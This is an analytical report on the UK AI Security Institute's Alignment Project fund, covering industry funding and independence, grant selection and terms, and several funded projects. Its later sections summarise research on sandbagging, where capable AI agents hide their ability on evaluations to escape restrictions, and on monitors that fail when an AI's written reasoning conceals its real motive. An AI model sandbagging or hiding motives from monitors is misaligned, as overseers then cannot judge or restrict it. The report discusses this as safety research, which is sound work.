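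The research gets done whatever the donor's motives, so those motives would be a poor reason to refuse £5.6 million. The donation would become a problem if ministers or the public treated it as evidence that the company's own models were safe.

Early access to results is a smaller concern, but the fund's terms could allow it. Grantees own their intellectual property but give "the Alignment Project" a free, worldwide licence that it can pass on to others. If "the Alignment Project" means the whole coalition, a company in it could perhaps use a grantee's invention without paying. The licence is not exclusive, so no company could use it to keep the invention from its rivals. Most of the research will probably become public anyway.

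The Systemic Safety Grants required researchers to publish what they learned. For the Alignment Project, AISI told applicants that any publishing restrictions would depend on the funder and the type of project, and advised them to check with the funder before releasing results. This was probably meant for start-ups with venture capital, which may have trade secrets. University teams with public money have less to worry about, but AISI could remove the doubt by guaranteeing every academic grantee the right to publish.

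Companies could have the most influence through the agenda, because it determines which research never happens. The fund pays for ways to make misaligned systems safer, which the UK government's official grant listing, *The Alignment Project*, calls "mitigations". AISI accepted proposals on governance and new threats as long as they served its priorities. But a proposal to investigate whether OpenAI had kept its safety promises, or whether some systems should exist at all, would fit the call badly.

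OpenAI cannot have caused the call's focus on technical fixes, because AISI wrote the call before OpenAI joined. Anthropic and AWS were founding partners and may have commented on it, but AISI has its own reasons for this focus, since its staff are mostly technical and other parts of government handle regulation. The more plausible worry is that companies and governments both want research that makes AI safe enough to sell and use, and that nobody in the coalition would mind if the project left out research that casts doubt on the whole enterprise.

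Defenders of the fund can point out that it pools the money, so researchers have no single donor to please. They can also point out that its assessment panel is independent of AISI's research sponsors, so no sponsor can vote for a project he or she helped to write. That rule does not keep funders off the panel, and AISI's other published rules do not appear to either.

Their best reply is that the fund supports work in economics, game theory, cryptography and complexity theory (the study of how hard problems are for computers), much of which has little to do with any company's plans. A theorem about whether a weak checker can catch a stronger system's mistakes will not make OpenAI's products look better, and OpenAI has little reason to prefer one answer.

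This reply is awkward for AISI's hopes of soft influence, because the further a topic lies from a company's plans, the less reason there is to suspect the company's money, but the less likely the company is to use the result. Research on how developers monitor their own AI agents would matter to them immediately, so their money would also do the most to compromise independence there. AISI might therefore use only public money for projects that could embarrass a developer and keep company money for theory.

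### Evidence from other sciences

The best evidence on whether sponsors sway research comes from medicine. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin, Mintzes and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 75 papers that compared drug and medical device studies by sponsor. Studies sponsored by manufacturers reported favourable efficacy results 1.27 times as often as other studies (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). At that rate, if 50 out of 100 other studies favoured a drug, about 64 out of 100 sponsored ones would. The sponsored studies also reached favourable conclusions 1.34 times as often.

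Bad methods did not seem to explain the difference. The two groups were similar on most of the standard checks, and the sponsored studies were better at blinding, which means keeping patients and doctors from knowing who received which treatment. But the sponsored studies' conclusions matched their own results less often. A company can get a favourable study honestly, and without errors that a check of the study would catch, by comparing its drug with a weak rival, testing only promising drugs, or describing modest results positively.

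Drug trials are only loosely comparable to the Alignment Project. A drug company pays for a trial of its own product, often designs it and may hold the data, and a good result can be worth billions. OpenAI gave money to a shared fund for projects that others had chosen, and few of them test anything it sells. The review also measured an association, so part of the gap may come from companies choosing to test drugs that were likely to work. If Lundh and colleagues' result applies to AI research at all, it applies to studies in which a developer pays researchers to evaluate its own model.

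Research on agendas is more relevant here. *The Influence of Industry Sponsorship on the Research Agenda* (Fabbri, Lai, Grundy and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 36 studies of whether industry money changes which questions scientists ask. In 19, researchers counted topics by sponsor and found that companies tended to favour work on things they could sell. Seven used internal company documents, which revealed strategies for steering whole fields towards topics that supported the companies' legal and political positions. The other ten used surveys and interviews, in which scientists were generally aware that industry money could influence what they studied.

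This pattern can arise even when the scientists are honest and their results are correct. If a food company pays for 50 studies of exercise and none of sugar, those studies will teach the public a lot about exercise and nothing about sugar. The Alignment Project differs because a government institute wrote its agenda before one company supplied a fifth of the money. A review of this kind also tends to find cases where someone already suspected a problem. Even so, any company influence on the fund is more likely to appear in the range of topics than in the results of individual projects.

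*The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021) compares technology companies' funding of universities with the tobacco industry's. Abdalla and Abdalla searched public records for the funding of computer science academics at four leading North American universities, and found that more than half of those whose funding they could trace had received money from large technology companies. They argued that such funding can help companies appear responsible, influence research questions and identify friendly academics.

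"The Grey Hoodie Project" did not measure whether the funded academics reached different conclusions from the others, so its comparison with tobacco rests on similar tactics. Tobacco companies spent decades hiding a danger that their own scientists knew about, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic talk about the dangers of AI in public. The four universities in the study are among the richest in the field, so the share of funded academics might be lower elsewhere.

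If company money is already common among leading AI academics, a pooled grant that includes OpenAI's contribution adds little to a typical grantee's conflicts of interest. Widespread company funding also makes independent review harder, because many of the people who know enough to judge an alignment proposal will have received it too. A fund that excluded everyone with such ties might have to rely on reviewers who do not understand the work.

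### When the companies that AISI tests help to pay

AISI looks for faults in OpenAI's models and also thanks OpenAI for its support, which is an uncomfortable position even though OpenAI is not, strictly speaking, paying its own regulator. Some of the backers are more closely linked to each other. The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee raised concerns in a letter about Matt Clifford, the chair of ARIA, who had taken a lobbying role with Anthropic and intended to remain at ARIA. Both organisations back the Alignment Project, so one person has had a role at two of its 16 backers, though there is no evidence that his appointment affected the project.

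After the February announcement, Mark Boost, chief executive of the British cloud company Civo, warned in Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026) against relying on large foreign technology companies with "undue influence" over national data. His complaint concerned data centres rather than alignment research, and Civo competes with Microsoft and AWS for customers.

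Funding grants gives companies little power over AISI. OpenAI's £5.6 million is less than a twentieth of the government's extra £120 million for the institute, and AISI could replace it. Voluntary access to unreleased models is much harder to replace. A company that withdrew access over an unwelcome finding would hurt AISI far more than one that cancelled a donation, and AISI would face that pressure even if no developer had ever paid for a grant.

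So far, OpenAI's funding does not seem to have stopped AISI from criticising it. In a letter to the Prime Minister nine months after OpenAI joined the fund, AISI criticised OpenAI's safety techniques as much as anyone's. But the criticism was general, and OpenAI might well agree with it, since OpenAI also warns about alignment when it argues for funding research. A harder test of OpenAI's influence would come if a grantee published evidence that a particular OpenAI safeguard did not work.

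AISI gained some influence over OpenAI as well. It persuaded the company to spend £5.6 million on projects that, by OpenAI's account, went through AISI's selection process. In its own fellowship, OpenAI set the priority areas and assigned its own researchers as mentors. If the two statements about selection are accurate, the Alignment Project is better for research independence than the fellowship. It is unclear how much the arrangement changed, because OpenAI might have spent the same money on outside research anyway.

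Britain has dealt with a similar problem in gambling. Gambling companies used to make voluntary donations for research on the harm gambling does, and they could choose how much to give and to whom. In April 2025 the government replaced this system with a compulsory levy. Part of the money goes to research through UKRI, which also backs the Alignment Project. Companies must pay whether or not they like the findings, and they get no publicity for paying.

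A levy on AI developers would remove most of the worries about credit and selection and raise money from companies that have so far given nothing. It would need an Act of Parliament, and because most of the developers are based abroad, the government would have to base the charge on their sales in Britain. The companies might also become less willing to show AISI their models. Without an Act, AISI could still publish how much each backer contributed, which projects it paid for and whether it scored applications, though this would achieve less.

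## How the Alignment Project chooses what gets studied

Sixteen organisations back the Alignment Project, but AISI ran the competition. Although the rules let other funders score proposals too, AISI's staff had more chances to influence the research because they wrote the research agenda, picked the shortlist and helped shortlisted applicants rewrite their proposals.

### The research agenda

The fund has two goals, according to UK AISI's *Our priority research areas*. One is to design AI systems that do not try to do dangerous things. The other, which researchers call control, is to prevent harm from systems that do try.

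UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Research Agenda* lists 11 areas, running roughly from theory to experiment. Cryptography, complexity theory and economics are at the theoretical end, and learning theory and cognitive science are in the middle. Interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), benchmarks and control are towards the experimental end.

AISI sorted the questions by discipline to attract people who had never worked on AI safety. Each page explains a problem and why it matters, and suggests reading. AISI advised visitors to go straight to their own field, so an economist could find a question in economics without first learning how engineers train a language model.

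Complexity theorists, who study how much computing a problem needs, know that checking an answer can be far easier than finding one, as with a sudoku. AISI hopes that people, or weaker AI systems, could supervise stronger ones in a similar way. One proposal is debate, in which two AI systems argue in front of a human judge, who rewards the one that gave the most true and useful information. The hope is that a lie is harder to defend than the truth when an equally capable opponent is looking for flaws.

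UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory* includes the question of how to tell whether several pieces of evidence are independent. Suppose an AI supports a claim with three studies, each with a 20% chance of being misleading. If the studies are independent, the chance that all three mislead is 0.8%. If they share one dataset and mislead only when it is faulty, the chance is still 20%, and a judge who just counts studies will be far too confident. The proof behind a recent version of debate assumes that claims have several independent pieces of evidence, so it offers no guarantee where they don't.

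The economics questions concern incentives. The economist Gabriel Carroll showed in 2015 that when an employer does not know everything a worker could do, the best contract pays the worker a fixed share of the results. A shop assistant paid 10% of the takings gains only when the shop does, whatever methods the assistant uses. But Carroll's result assumes that the worker cannot badly hurt the employer, and an AI system might be able to. In *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, UK AISI asks what arrangement would be best when reducing the chance of disaster makes the worker less useful.

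Learning theory studies what a system learns from its training examples. Many different models can fit the same examples. For example, if the people rating a model's answers always know the truth, a model that has learned to be honest and one that has learned to please will get the same ratings. They will behave differently only when a user is mistaken about something. AISI wants to know whether measurements taken during training could reveal which kind of model is forming, early enough to change course (UK AISI's *Learning Theory* has the full list of questions). A developer could use such a measurement to stop a bad training run before paying for all of it. Most university teams can test such measurements only on small models, though, and the results may not hold for large ones.

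Cognitive scientists can study the people who supervise AI models. Developers train models partly on human ratings, and raters make mistakes, often the same ones. One question in UK AISI's *Cognitive Science* is whether giving more weight to confident raters would help. It should help if confident raters are usually right, but it would make things worse if well-written wrong answers make raters feel sure. A psychology lab could test much of this with volunteers and an ordinary chatbot.

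### Whose questions are they?

AISI said it had deliberately chosen areas that the AI safety community "currently underrates". It also admitted that its coverage was uneven because some pages reflected what its own teams and collaborators had worked on. When it posted the agenda on LessWrong, a forum popular with safety researchers, AISI explained that many of the alignment questions therefore concern debate and other ways of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. Debate appears in all four areas above. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist at the time, was the lead author of the 2018 paper that proposed it.

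UK AISI's alignment team wrote in its agenda that it aimed to "conduct and fund" theoretical research that would strengthen its approach to showing that a system is safe. The Alignment Project is therefore partly a way for the team to get more people working on its own programme.

This makes sense because the staff know where the gaps are and can judge whether a proposal would fill one. But if debate fails, much of the research will lose its point at once. In experiments at OpenAI in 2020, dishonest debaters could win by using ambiguous language or arguments whose flaws were hard to find. Researchers have since designed a version of debate that should, in theory, avoid the second problem. According to UK AISI, nobody had tested it, so the agenda includes a request to try it on people.

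Developers also had some influence, because AISI told applicants to look for ideas in lists of problems by Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the nonprofit Redwood Research. A university researcher could take a question from Anthropic's list and win a grant to study it, with the government paying part of the cost.

AISI's list includes some questions on which it knew of no earlier work. One is how quickly a model forgets its safety training as developers train it further, and whether anyone can prove a limit on how much it forgets. These questions allow a fairly clear test of whether the agenda changes what researchers study. If papers on them start to appear, especially from grantees, the agenda is probably part of the reason. If nobody takes them up, applicants probably used the agenda to label work they already wanted to do.

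The fund also has seven outside advisers, whose job is to "guide the direction and research focus", in the words of UK AISI. Besides Bengio, Kolter and Levine, they are:

- Shafi Goldwasser, a computer scientist at Berkeley
- Andrea Lincoln, a computer scientist at Boston University
- Marcelo Mattar, a psychologist and neuroscientist at New York University
- Buck Shlegeris, the head of Redwood Research

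Their interests fit the agenda well. Goldwasser and Lincoln both praised the project for seeking provable guarantees. AISI's complexity page cites several of Goldwasser's papers and includes a question about extending the theory of debate to an approach that Bengio has proposed. None of the seven is an economist, although economics is one of the 11 areas.

It is hard to tell how much the advisers did. Boston University's *Andrea Lincoln appointed to expert advisory board* (2025) quotes the government's launch announcement, which described the project as "guided by" them. But the agenda was ready when the fund opened, so they may have helped write it, commented on a draft or only been listed as advisers. They may not be able to change it soon, because the UK AI Security Institute has since said it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026.

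### From 800 applications to 60 grants

The dates in this table come from the UK AI Security Institute's instructions to applicants, and the numbers come from its announcement of the awards.

| Step | Planned date in 2025 | Who decides | Proposals at the end of the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expression of interest | By 10 September | Applicants | Over 800 |
| Shortlist | 17 September | AISI's research sponsors | 101 |
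| Full proposal | By 15 October | Applicants, with a sponsor's advice | Up to 101 |
| Final assessment | 5 to 19 November | Independent panel, then a selection board | 60 |

The 800 applications came from 466 institutions in 42 countries, and at most 7.5% succeeded. The Systemic Safety Grants had a similar success rate, with 20 winners from more than 300 applicants. The European Research Council, which funds scientists in every field, had about twice the success rate for its 2024 Starting Grants, funding 494 of 3,474 proposals (14%). The comparison is rough because the council's applicants are early-career researchers who must write a long proposal, whereas anyone with an eligible host could send AISI one or more short application forms.

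Without the late money from OpenAI and others, only about 4% of applications would have succeeded. For shortlisted teams, the extra money raised the chance of success from about one in three to three in five.

In the expression of interest, applicants had 500 words for the problem and their solution, 500 for deliverables and a timetable, and 200 for the budget. They also listed up to five relevant publications or other outputs and had to choose the area of the agenda that best fitted their project, according to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*. AISI was open to good ideas from outside the agenda, but applicants still had to assign them to one of its areas.

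According to the UK AI Security Institute's answers to applicants' questions, research sponsors assessed the applications after eligibility checks. The 800 applications, at up to 1,200 words each, could total almost a million words, and the timetable allowed a week after the deadline for shortlisting. The sponsors could have started earlier, since applications opened on 30 July, but most people apply close to the deadline.

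AISI had the most power over the content of the research at this stage. About 700 applications failed here, against 41 at the next stage, so AISI's own staff made roughly 94% of the rejections. The independent panel never saw those 700 proposals, and the applicants got no individual feedback. A few lines on why AISI had turned them down would have been an easy way to influence their next projects.

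The sponsors used five criteria, and a proposal had to pass all of them:

1. *Relevance*: does the project serve the fund's goals?
2. *Feasibility*: can the team do it with the time and money requested?
3. *Innovation*: does it go beyond small improvements to existing work?
4. *Actionability*: will it produce something that others can use, and how will it reach them?
5. *Capacity*: does the team have the skills and record to deliver?

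Innovation and feasibility conflict because it is hard to show in advance that an original idea will work. Short timetables worsen the conflict. AISI recommended four to six months for projects it funded directly, and six to 24 months for the fund as a whole. Four months is enough to extend a result a team already has, but very little time for a mathematician to learn a new field and prove something in it.

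Newcomers are also at a disadvantage on capacity. AISI welcomed people who were "just beginning to explore" alignment, but it warned that approval was less likely for anyone without evidence of successful work in the field. If "the field" means alignment, the warning discourages the same people AISI welcomed, though AISI may have meant the applicant's own discipline. The grants also cannot pay for training, because AISI expected teams to already have the skills they needed.

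Actionability is the criterion most closely related to whether developers will use the research. Applicants had to consider the needs of industry or regulators and explain how they would share their findings. When asked how it would make the results practical for developers and regulators, AISI cited this criterion and described no other measures, so it seems to have left most of that work to the grantees.

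The five criteria don't include additionality, which AISI made a condition of the Challenge Fund. The closest requirement was in the budget section of the form, where applicants had to explain why they needed AISI's help to do the work. They had 200 words to cover both this and their costs, so the explanations can't have been very thorough.

Each shortlisted team then worked with a research sponsor on its full proposal. The timetable allowed four weeks for this, though AISI told applicants it usually took three. Sponsors could advise on scope, method, risks and budget, and they checked the final version before the team submitted it.

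They also helped teams to sharpen their "theory of change", an account of how a project would lead to some benefit. For example, if a theorist wanted to prove a result about debate, a sponsor might ask who would use the theorem, and the theorist might respond by adding a small experiment with human judges. That would change the research, and could easily improve it. Applicants were free to ignore such advice, but few would do so lightly when the adviser's employer was running the competition.

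A panel assessed the full proposals and made recommendations, and a selection board made the decisions. The sponsors had no seat on the panel. AISI does not appear to have named the members of the panel or the board.

AISI assured applicants that it had no preference between theory and experiment, or between short-term and long-term results. The panel could still have favoured some kinds of work, since it and the board rejected two in five proposals. But they could only choose among projects that AISI's staff had already selected and helped to shape.

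### What grantees sign

A university or nonprofit with a grant from the British government signs DSIT's standard agreement. Winners had either one or two weeks to sign, according to AISI's documents. That is quick for a university's legal office, but the terms were not negotiable, so there was little legal work to do.

The agreement seems to leave grantees free to publish. It contains no obvious requirement to ask permission, and grantees may charge the cost of publishing to the grant. It defines confidential information broadly enough to include anything either side develops during the project, but the duty of secrecy covers only the department's information, and the grantee owns the results. AISI's advice to check before publishing is probably a courtesy in most cases, but a cautious junior researcher might treat it as a rule.

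The agreement also seems to include no security review, which is surprising for the AI Security Institute. A grantee who discovered a new way to make models misbehave would apparently have no duty to show AISI the paper before releasing it. The agreement requires compliance with export control law, but it mentions national security only in relation to changes in the grantee's ownership. AISI would often hear about a dangerous result anyway through the monthly reports. The lack of a formal veto is good for independence, and it probably carries little risk for the kind of theory that makes up much of the agenda.

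The agreement removes some of the doubt about whether companies in the coalition could use grantees' inventions for free. It gives the licence to the department, for the purpose of supporting other projects. The department can pass the licence on to anyone, but OpenAI would have to ask the department for it.

DSIT keeps considerable control over the research after it awards a grant. Grantees report every month against agreed measures, and after each review DSIT may raise or cut the grant, change the measures or end the agreement. It can change the project's scope by giving reasonable written notice, but the grantee may not change the funded work. Either side can end the agreement with 30 working days' notice. DSIT can also stop a grantee from accepting other funding for the project, which could matter if a developer offered to pay for a larger experiment.

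These powers do not seem to have been written with alignment in mind. DSIT's *Grant Funding Letter* for a pilot scheme to improve workers' AI skills contains similar terms. AISI's sample agreement still contained an official's margin note about whether to change a clause, and a bank form with UAE dirhams filled in as the currency. There is no public sign that DSIT has used its powers to redirect a project.

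The monthly milestones may matter more in practice. A mathematician can promise a literature review, a draft or a talk by a given month, but not a proof. Experiments are easier to divide into monthly pieces, so the payment system slightly favours them, although the agenda leans towards theory.

### Payment in arrears

DSIT pays only after the grantee has done the work and paid for it. Suppose a small nonprofit starts a six-month project on 1 January that costs £15,000 a month. It pays January's salaries and submits its claim by mid-February. DSIT pays within 30 days of approving the claim, so if it approves at once, the money arrives by mid-March. By then the nonprofit has also paid February's salaries and is £30,000 out of pocket. If approval takes a few weeks, it must pay for March as well, leaving it £45,000 out of pocket, half of the £90,000 grant.

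A nonprofit with three employees may not have that much in reserve, and under the agreement it needs DSIT's written consent to borrow money in connection with the grant. A grantee abroad may also have to pay bank charges and bear the exchange-rate risk. If a milestone is late, the payment can be late too, just when the team may need more time.

In exceptional cases AISI would consider making one payment in advance, and it could match independent researchers with an organisation to manage their grant. Monthly payments are also much easier on grantees than the Challenge Fund's original plan to pay at the end. But the system still favours large institutions, and it probably discourages some small groups from applying. This is a pity, because small groups do a good deal of alignment research and have fewer other sources of money than professors do.

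### Steering or subsidy

The main argument that AISI steers research is based on its shortlisting. A broad call can still lead to narrow funding, and AISI's staff rejected seven of every eight applicants using criteria they had written themselves. They then advised the rest on their proposals and stayed involved afterwards, usually through monthly calls. AISI advertised its alignment team's help in "shaping projects". The agenda might also influence people who never apply, since anyone can read it. AISI gave such influence as one reason for publishing its wider research agenda, which it hoped would "galvanise other research bodies".

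The opposing argument is that a fund with 11 areas, and room for ideas outside them, will mostly pay people for what they already do. The projects are short, the money cannot be spent on training, and applicants need a good record. A researcher can describe existing work in alignment terms in 500 words, and AISI barely asked whether the work needed its money. For example, the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris won a grant to apply information design to AI. AISI's economics page cites their earlier work on information design.

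I would not call that a pure subsidy, though, because they could have spent the time applying the same tools to auctions or advertising. 

Their grant changes the subject of their work but not its methods, which is probably the most common way a short grant can steer research.

The 41 shortlisted teams that did not win funding received a sponsor's advice but no money, so their later work could show how much each part of the process matters. If they did the projects anyway, the money added little. If their later work is closer to AISI's agenda than that of the 700 teams rejected earlier, the sponsors may have had an effect of their own. Both comparisons would be biased because AISI picked the stronger proposals at each stage, but they would be better evidence than the winners' own accounts.

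## What the first 60 alignment projects study and have produced

Researchers in 42 countries applied, and the 60 winning projects come from eight countries, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology. AISI's announcement mentions a full list of winners but describes only three projects. Grantees, their employers and the Canadian funder have described at least eight more. The table covers those 11 projects.

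| Project | Lead institution | Country | Main tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientist AI | LawZero | Canada | Machine learning |
| Mechanism and information design | Yale and MIT | US | Economics |
| Predictable training | Stanford | US | Physics |
| A Mathematical Model of Misalignment | Stanford | US | Mathematical modelling |
| (Mis)aligned Preferences | Stanford | US | Statistics |
| Models' awareness of tests | ELLIS Institute Tübingen | Germany | Machine learning |
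| Alignment midtraining | Arcadia Impact | UK | Machine learning |
| Safety guarantees for groups of AI agents | University of Toronto | Canada | Game theory |
| Simulated physics data | University of Toronto | Canada | Physics |
| Corrective training after release | University of Alberta | Canada | Statistics |
| Rare failures | University of Alberta | Canada | Statistics |

Universities lead eight of these projects, and nonprofits or research institutes lead the other three. Five are in Canada, four in the United States, and one each in Germany and the UK.

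These proportions probably don't hold for all 60. Canada published every grant it paid for, so Canadian projects are easy to find. One British project out of 11 looks low for a fund run by the British government, but British universities may have publicised their grants less. The UK AI Security Institute named cognitive science among the winners' fields, but nobody in the table works mainly in it. The table also has nothing on cryptography or complexity theory, though both are on the fund's agenda.

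### The size of the grants

The average award of £450,000 is an upper estimate. Tech.eu's *UK's AISI launches coalition to protect against advanced AI* (2025) lists Amazon's cloud credits separately from the grants. If the £27 million includes those credits, the average cash award falls to about £370,000. It would be lower still if AISI has not awarded the whole sum.

The four Canadian grants might explain why AISI first announced 60 projects and later claimed over 60. Brooks wrote that those projects "join" the Alignment Project but did not indicate whether they were among the 60. If they were additional, the total would be 64 and the average about £420,000 per project.

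The grants also vary widely in size. The Canadian grants are each worth less than £90,000 for the first year. The ELLIS Institute (2026), a German research institute, said its grant would pay five people to work full time for two years. If each of them costs £70,000 a year with overheads, the grant comes to £700,000. AISI was evidently willing to fund work well beyond the four to six months it had recommended.

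The ELLIS Institute announced its grant on 10 February 2026, nine days before OpenAI announced its contribution. AISI had therefore chosen at least one recipient before OpenAI's announcement, which fits OpenAI's account of the selection.

### Scientist AI

Language models learn to predict text written by people, some of whom were lying, selling something or mistaken, so the models also learn to produce such text. LawZero, Yoshua Bengio's nonprofit, wants to build a system that estimates how likely a statement is to be true and has no goals that would favor one answer over another.

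LawZero starts by changing the training data, using a "contextualization" system that tracks where web text came from and how far to trust it. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), a paper on the theory behind Scientist AI, treats verified measurements, proofs and the results of running programs as facts, and everything else as a record that a particular source made a claim. If a website says a pill cures colds, for example, the model learns only that the website said so.

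The model then has to infer why the source made the claim. Suppose it starts by giving the pill a 10% chance of working, and the website sells the pill. Sellers might praise a pill 95% of the time if it works and 90% of the time if it doesn't, so by Bayes' rule the praise raises the probability only to 10.5%. A clinical trial is better evidence. If trials find a benefit 80% of the time when a pill works and 5% of the time when it doesn't, one positive trial raises the probability from 10% to 64%. A thousand copies of the seller's advertisement would barely change the model's estimate, whereas a model trained only to predict text would learn to repeat the advertisement.

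The argument for honesty is that once the data and starting assumptions are fixed, each statement has one correct probability, and training rewards the model for getting close to it. Training on human ratings may instead reward a pleasant answer over a true one, if the rater prefers it.

LawZero also plans to split the system into one component that proposes hypotheses and another that checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. LawZero trains the checker to have as little agency as possible, meaning that it should not pursue goals of its own and so should have no reason to deceive people.

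A successful system would give reliable probabilities, so that about 70% of the statements it rates as 70% likely are true. The hard test would be questions that most of the internet gets wrong.

There are good reasons for doubt. Somebody has to decide which facts count as verified, and the model will treat any mistakes they make as verified too. No computer can calculate exact probabilities for every statement, so a real system can only approximate them. The argument shows that training aims at honesty, but a trained model can still fall short of that aim in systematic ways. Even a system with no goals can help a user pursue theirs, since the user could ask which of ten plans is most likely to succeed and then carry it out.

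A developer could most easily use such a system to check its other models, which would not require retraining its main model. Before an AI agent deleted a database, for example, the checker would estimate the chance of serious harm, and the software would block the action if the estimate was too high. Replacing ordinary training with LawZero's method would take much more work, because the developer would have to sort and label an enormous amount of text.

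Bengio and colleagues proposed Scientist AI in February 2025, five months before the fund opened, and LawZero would presumably have pursued the idea without the grant. The grant probably let LawZero do more of the work or do it sooner.

### Rules for an agent with hidden aims

Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are using their grant to apply mechanism design to AI. This branch of economics studies how to write rules for people whose wishes and knowledge are private. For example, an auctioneer doesn't know what a painting is worth to each bidder, but good auction rules can give bidders a reason to reveal it.

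The projects' first results appeared in September 2026. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) acknowledges financial support from the Alignment Project and describes the work as preliminary. Andrew Koh is at Columbia and Google DeepMind.

The paper starts from a designer, such as a developer, who knows neither what an AI agent wants nor what it can do. The interaction has five steps:

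1. The designer commits to a rule that sets the agent's rewards or permissions.
2. The agent, which knows its own aims and abilities, reports them. Its score on a safety evaluation can serve as the report.
3. The designer's system replies, for instance with a recommended action.
4. The agent learns something about the situation and acts.
5. The agent gets its own payoff plus the reward, and the human gets whatever the action was worth to the human.

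An agent can cheat twice here, first by misreporting its type and then by disobeying the recommendation. Bergemann and colleagues assume that a capable AI agent can pass for a weaker one but not the reverse, just as a strong chess player can lose on purpose but a beginner cannot play like a grandmaster.

With that assumption, they prove that the designer need only consider rules under which every agent reports honestly and then obeys, because these can produce any behaviour that a more complicated rule could. They also work out exactly which behaviours are achievable. Roughly, a behaviour is achievable if no ring of agents could raise their total payoff by each taking the next one's treatment, counting only the swaps that their abilities allow.

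The most useful application is to sandbagging, when an AI model deliberately does badly on a test. In the mathematical model, the designer runs an evaluation and then decides which actions to permit. The best action matches the state of the world, and the human's loss is the square of the error. If the right action is 5, an agent with a bias of 2 prefers 7, which gives a loss of 4. With a bias of 4, the loss would be 16.

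Bergemann and colleagues show that when more capable agents are also less biased, the designer does as well as if the agent's ability and bias were public knowledge. The designer wants to give more capable agents more freedom, so they have no reason to hide their ability. When more capable agents are more biased, the designer wants to restrict them, so they hide their ability to avoid the restrictions. The evaluation then achieves nothing, and the designer can do no better than to give every agent the same permissions.

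This matters because developers use evaluations to decide how widely to release an AI model. In the paper's model, whether evaluations help depends on whether ability and alignment rise together, which nobody has settled for real systems. The paper cannot answer that question, but it shows what a developer would need to measure.

Other results depend on stronger assumptions. Bergemann and colleagues study a weak, biased AI monitor that sets the rewards for a stronger AI. They construct a menu of rewards that leads to the human's preferred action whatever the two AIs' biases are. But the monitor has to see the stronger AI's bias, perhaps by reading its written reasoning, and the guarantee fails if that reasoning leaves out the real motive.

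Another result shows that a designer can produce any outcome by having agents report on each other, provided that the agents hold distinct beliefs about one another and that rewards are unlimited and come at no cost to the designer. The assumption about rewards fits AI training better than employment, because a reward in training is only a number. But engineers cannot raise that number indefinitely and expect training to work normally, so the result is better taken as a theoretical limit than as a practical method.

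AISI said the grant would support work on how AI systems adapt to their users over time and on "memory design", the choice of what a system remembers or forgets. Neither topic is among the paper's five examples. The grantees may be studying them separately, or the project may have changed direction.

The mathematical tools are much older than the grant, and some date from the 1980s. One part builds on ideas that Koh published with a colleague in 2025. The application to AI is probably mostly new, though the paper gives no start date. Proving the theorems did not require access to any AI models. Experiments are needed to test whether real systems behave like the agents in the theorems, and Bergemann and colleagues hope others will run them.

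### Training as a physics problem

Engineers train a model by adjusting millions or billions of numbers to reduce its errors, using a procedure called an optimiser. A common picture is a ball rolling downhill in a landscape where height stands for error, with friction slowing the ball until it settles in a valley. There are many valleys, and it is hard to predict which one the ball will end up in. Which valley it reaches may matter for safety, because models that fit the same examples can still behave differently.

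Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are working on Energy Conserving Descent, an optimiser that behaves like a ball rolling without friction over a landscape whose height represents error. The ball never loses energy, so it never settles. It moves chaotically, but physicists can calculate how much time such a system spends in each region. The researchers choose the equations so that the ball spends most of its time where errors are low. They cannot predict where it will be at a given moment, but they can calculate the probability of finding it in each region.

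Silverstein and Ganguli will next test the method on larger models. They will also test a change to the attention block, the part of a modern language model that works out which words bear on which others. The standard design contains redundancy, because applying one rotation to two of its sets of numbers doesn't change the output. Similarly, if a model uses only the product of two numbers, 3 × 4 and 2 × 6 give the same model. Removing the redundancy leaves the optimiser with fewer pointless directions to explore.

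Finally, they will try to use this predictability. AISI hopes that the method could steer training towards "more complex, aligned solutions rather than simpler, misaligned ones". The earlier results are a long way from that, because the odds of landing in a low-error region do not show which of those regions contains an honest model. It is also only a guess that aligned solutions are the more complex ones.

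Both technical ideas existed before the awards. In *Improving Energy Conserving Descent for Machine Learning* (2023), De Luca, Gatti and Silverstein compared a version of the optimiser with three popular ones on a wide range of problems and found that it matched or beat the best of them on each. *Symmetry Breaking in Transformers for Efficient and Interpretable Training* came out in January 2026, the month before AISI announced the winners. Its acknowledgements credit two American science funders, the Simons Foundation and the Miller Institute, along with Anthropic for a trial subscription to its coding assistant. The grant seems to add the safety part of the project.

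Developers might adopt this work for reasons unrelated to safety. An optimiser that trains models faster would save them a lot of money. It would also help them build more capable models sooner, which AISI may not want.

### A test of alignment midtraining

Developers cannot show a model the right behaviour for every situation it will meet. One proposed remedy is alignment midtraining, an extra stage between the initial training on general text and the later training as an assistant. In this stage, developers train the model on many documents about the principles it should follow, hoping that it will apply them to situations the training did not cover.

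*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) examined how well alignment midtraining works. Most of the researchers work at Arcadia Impact, a British nonprofit, and one is at Resolution, which AISI's former chief scientist co-founded. The Alignment Project and Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, jointly paid for the research.

The researchers invented a game in which a model sends ships on trading runs, picking one of five ships for each run. A model with the "Coin" motive picks the most profitable ship, and a model with the "Charter" motive follows a list of seven rules. Because the game is new, the models could not have learned its rules in earlier training.

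The researchers used open-weight models, which anyone can download, with up to 110 billion parameters. They gave some models documents about Charter-following dispatchers and others documents about profit-seeking ones. Then they trained the models on 8,192 examples in which both motives led to the same choice, so the models could not tell from the examples alone which motive was right. Finally, they tested the models on cases where the motives conflicted.

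Midtraining worked well at first. In the largest model, 190 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of Charter documents led to the Charter choice 90% of the time, and the profit documents led to the profitable choice 92% of the time.

Then the researchers replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured the opposite motive. The Charter model followed the Charter 13% of the time, down from 90%, and the Coin model chose profit 46% of the time, down from 92%. Baines and colleagues put the conflicting data at 45,000 tokens in one place and 80,000 in another. By either figure, the midtraining data was more than 2,000 times as large.

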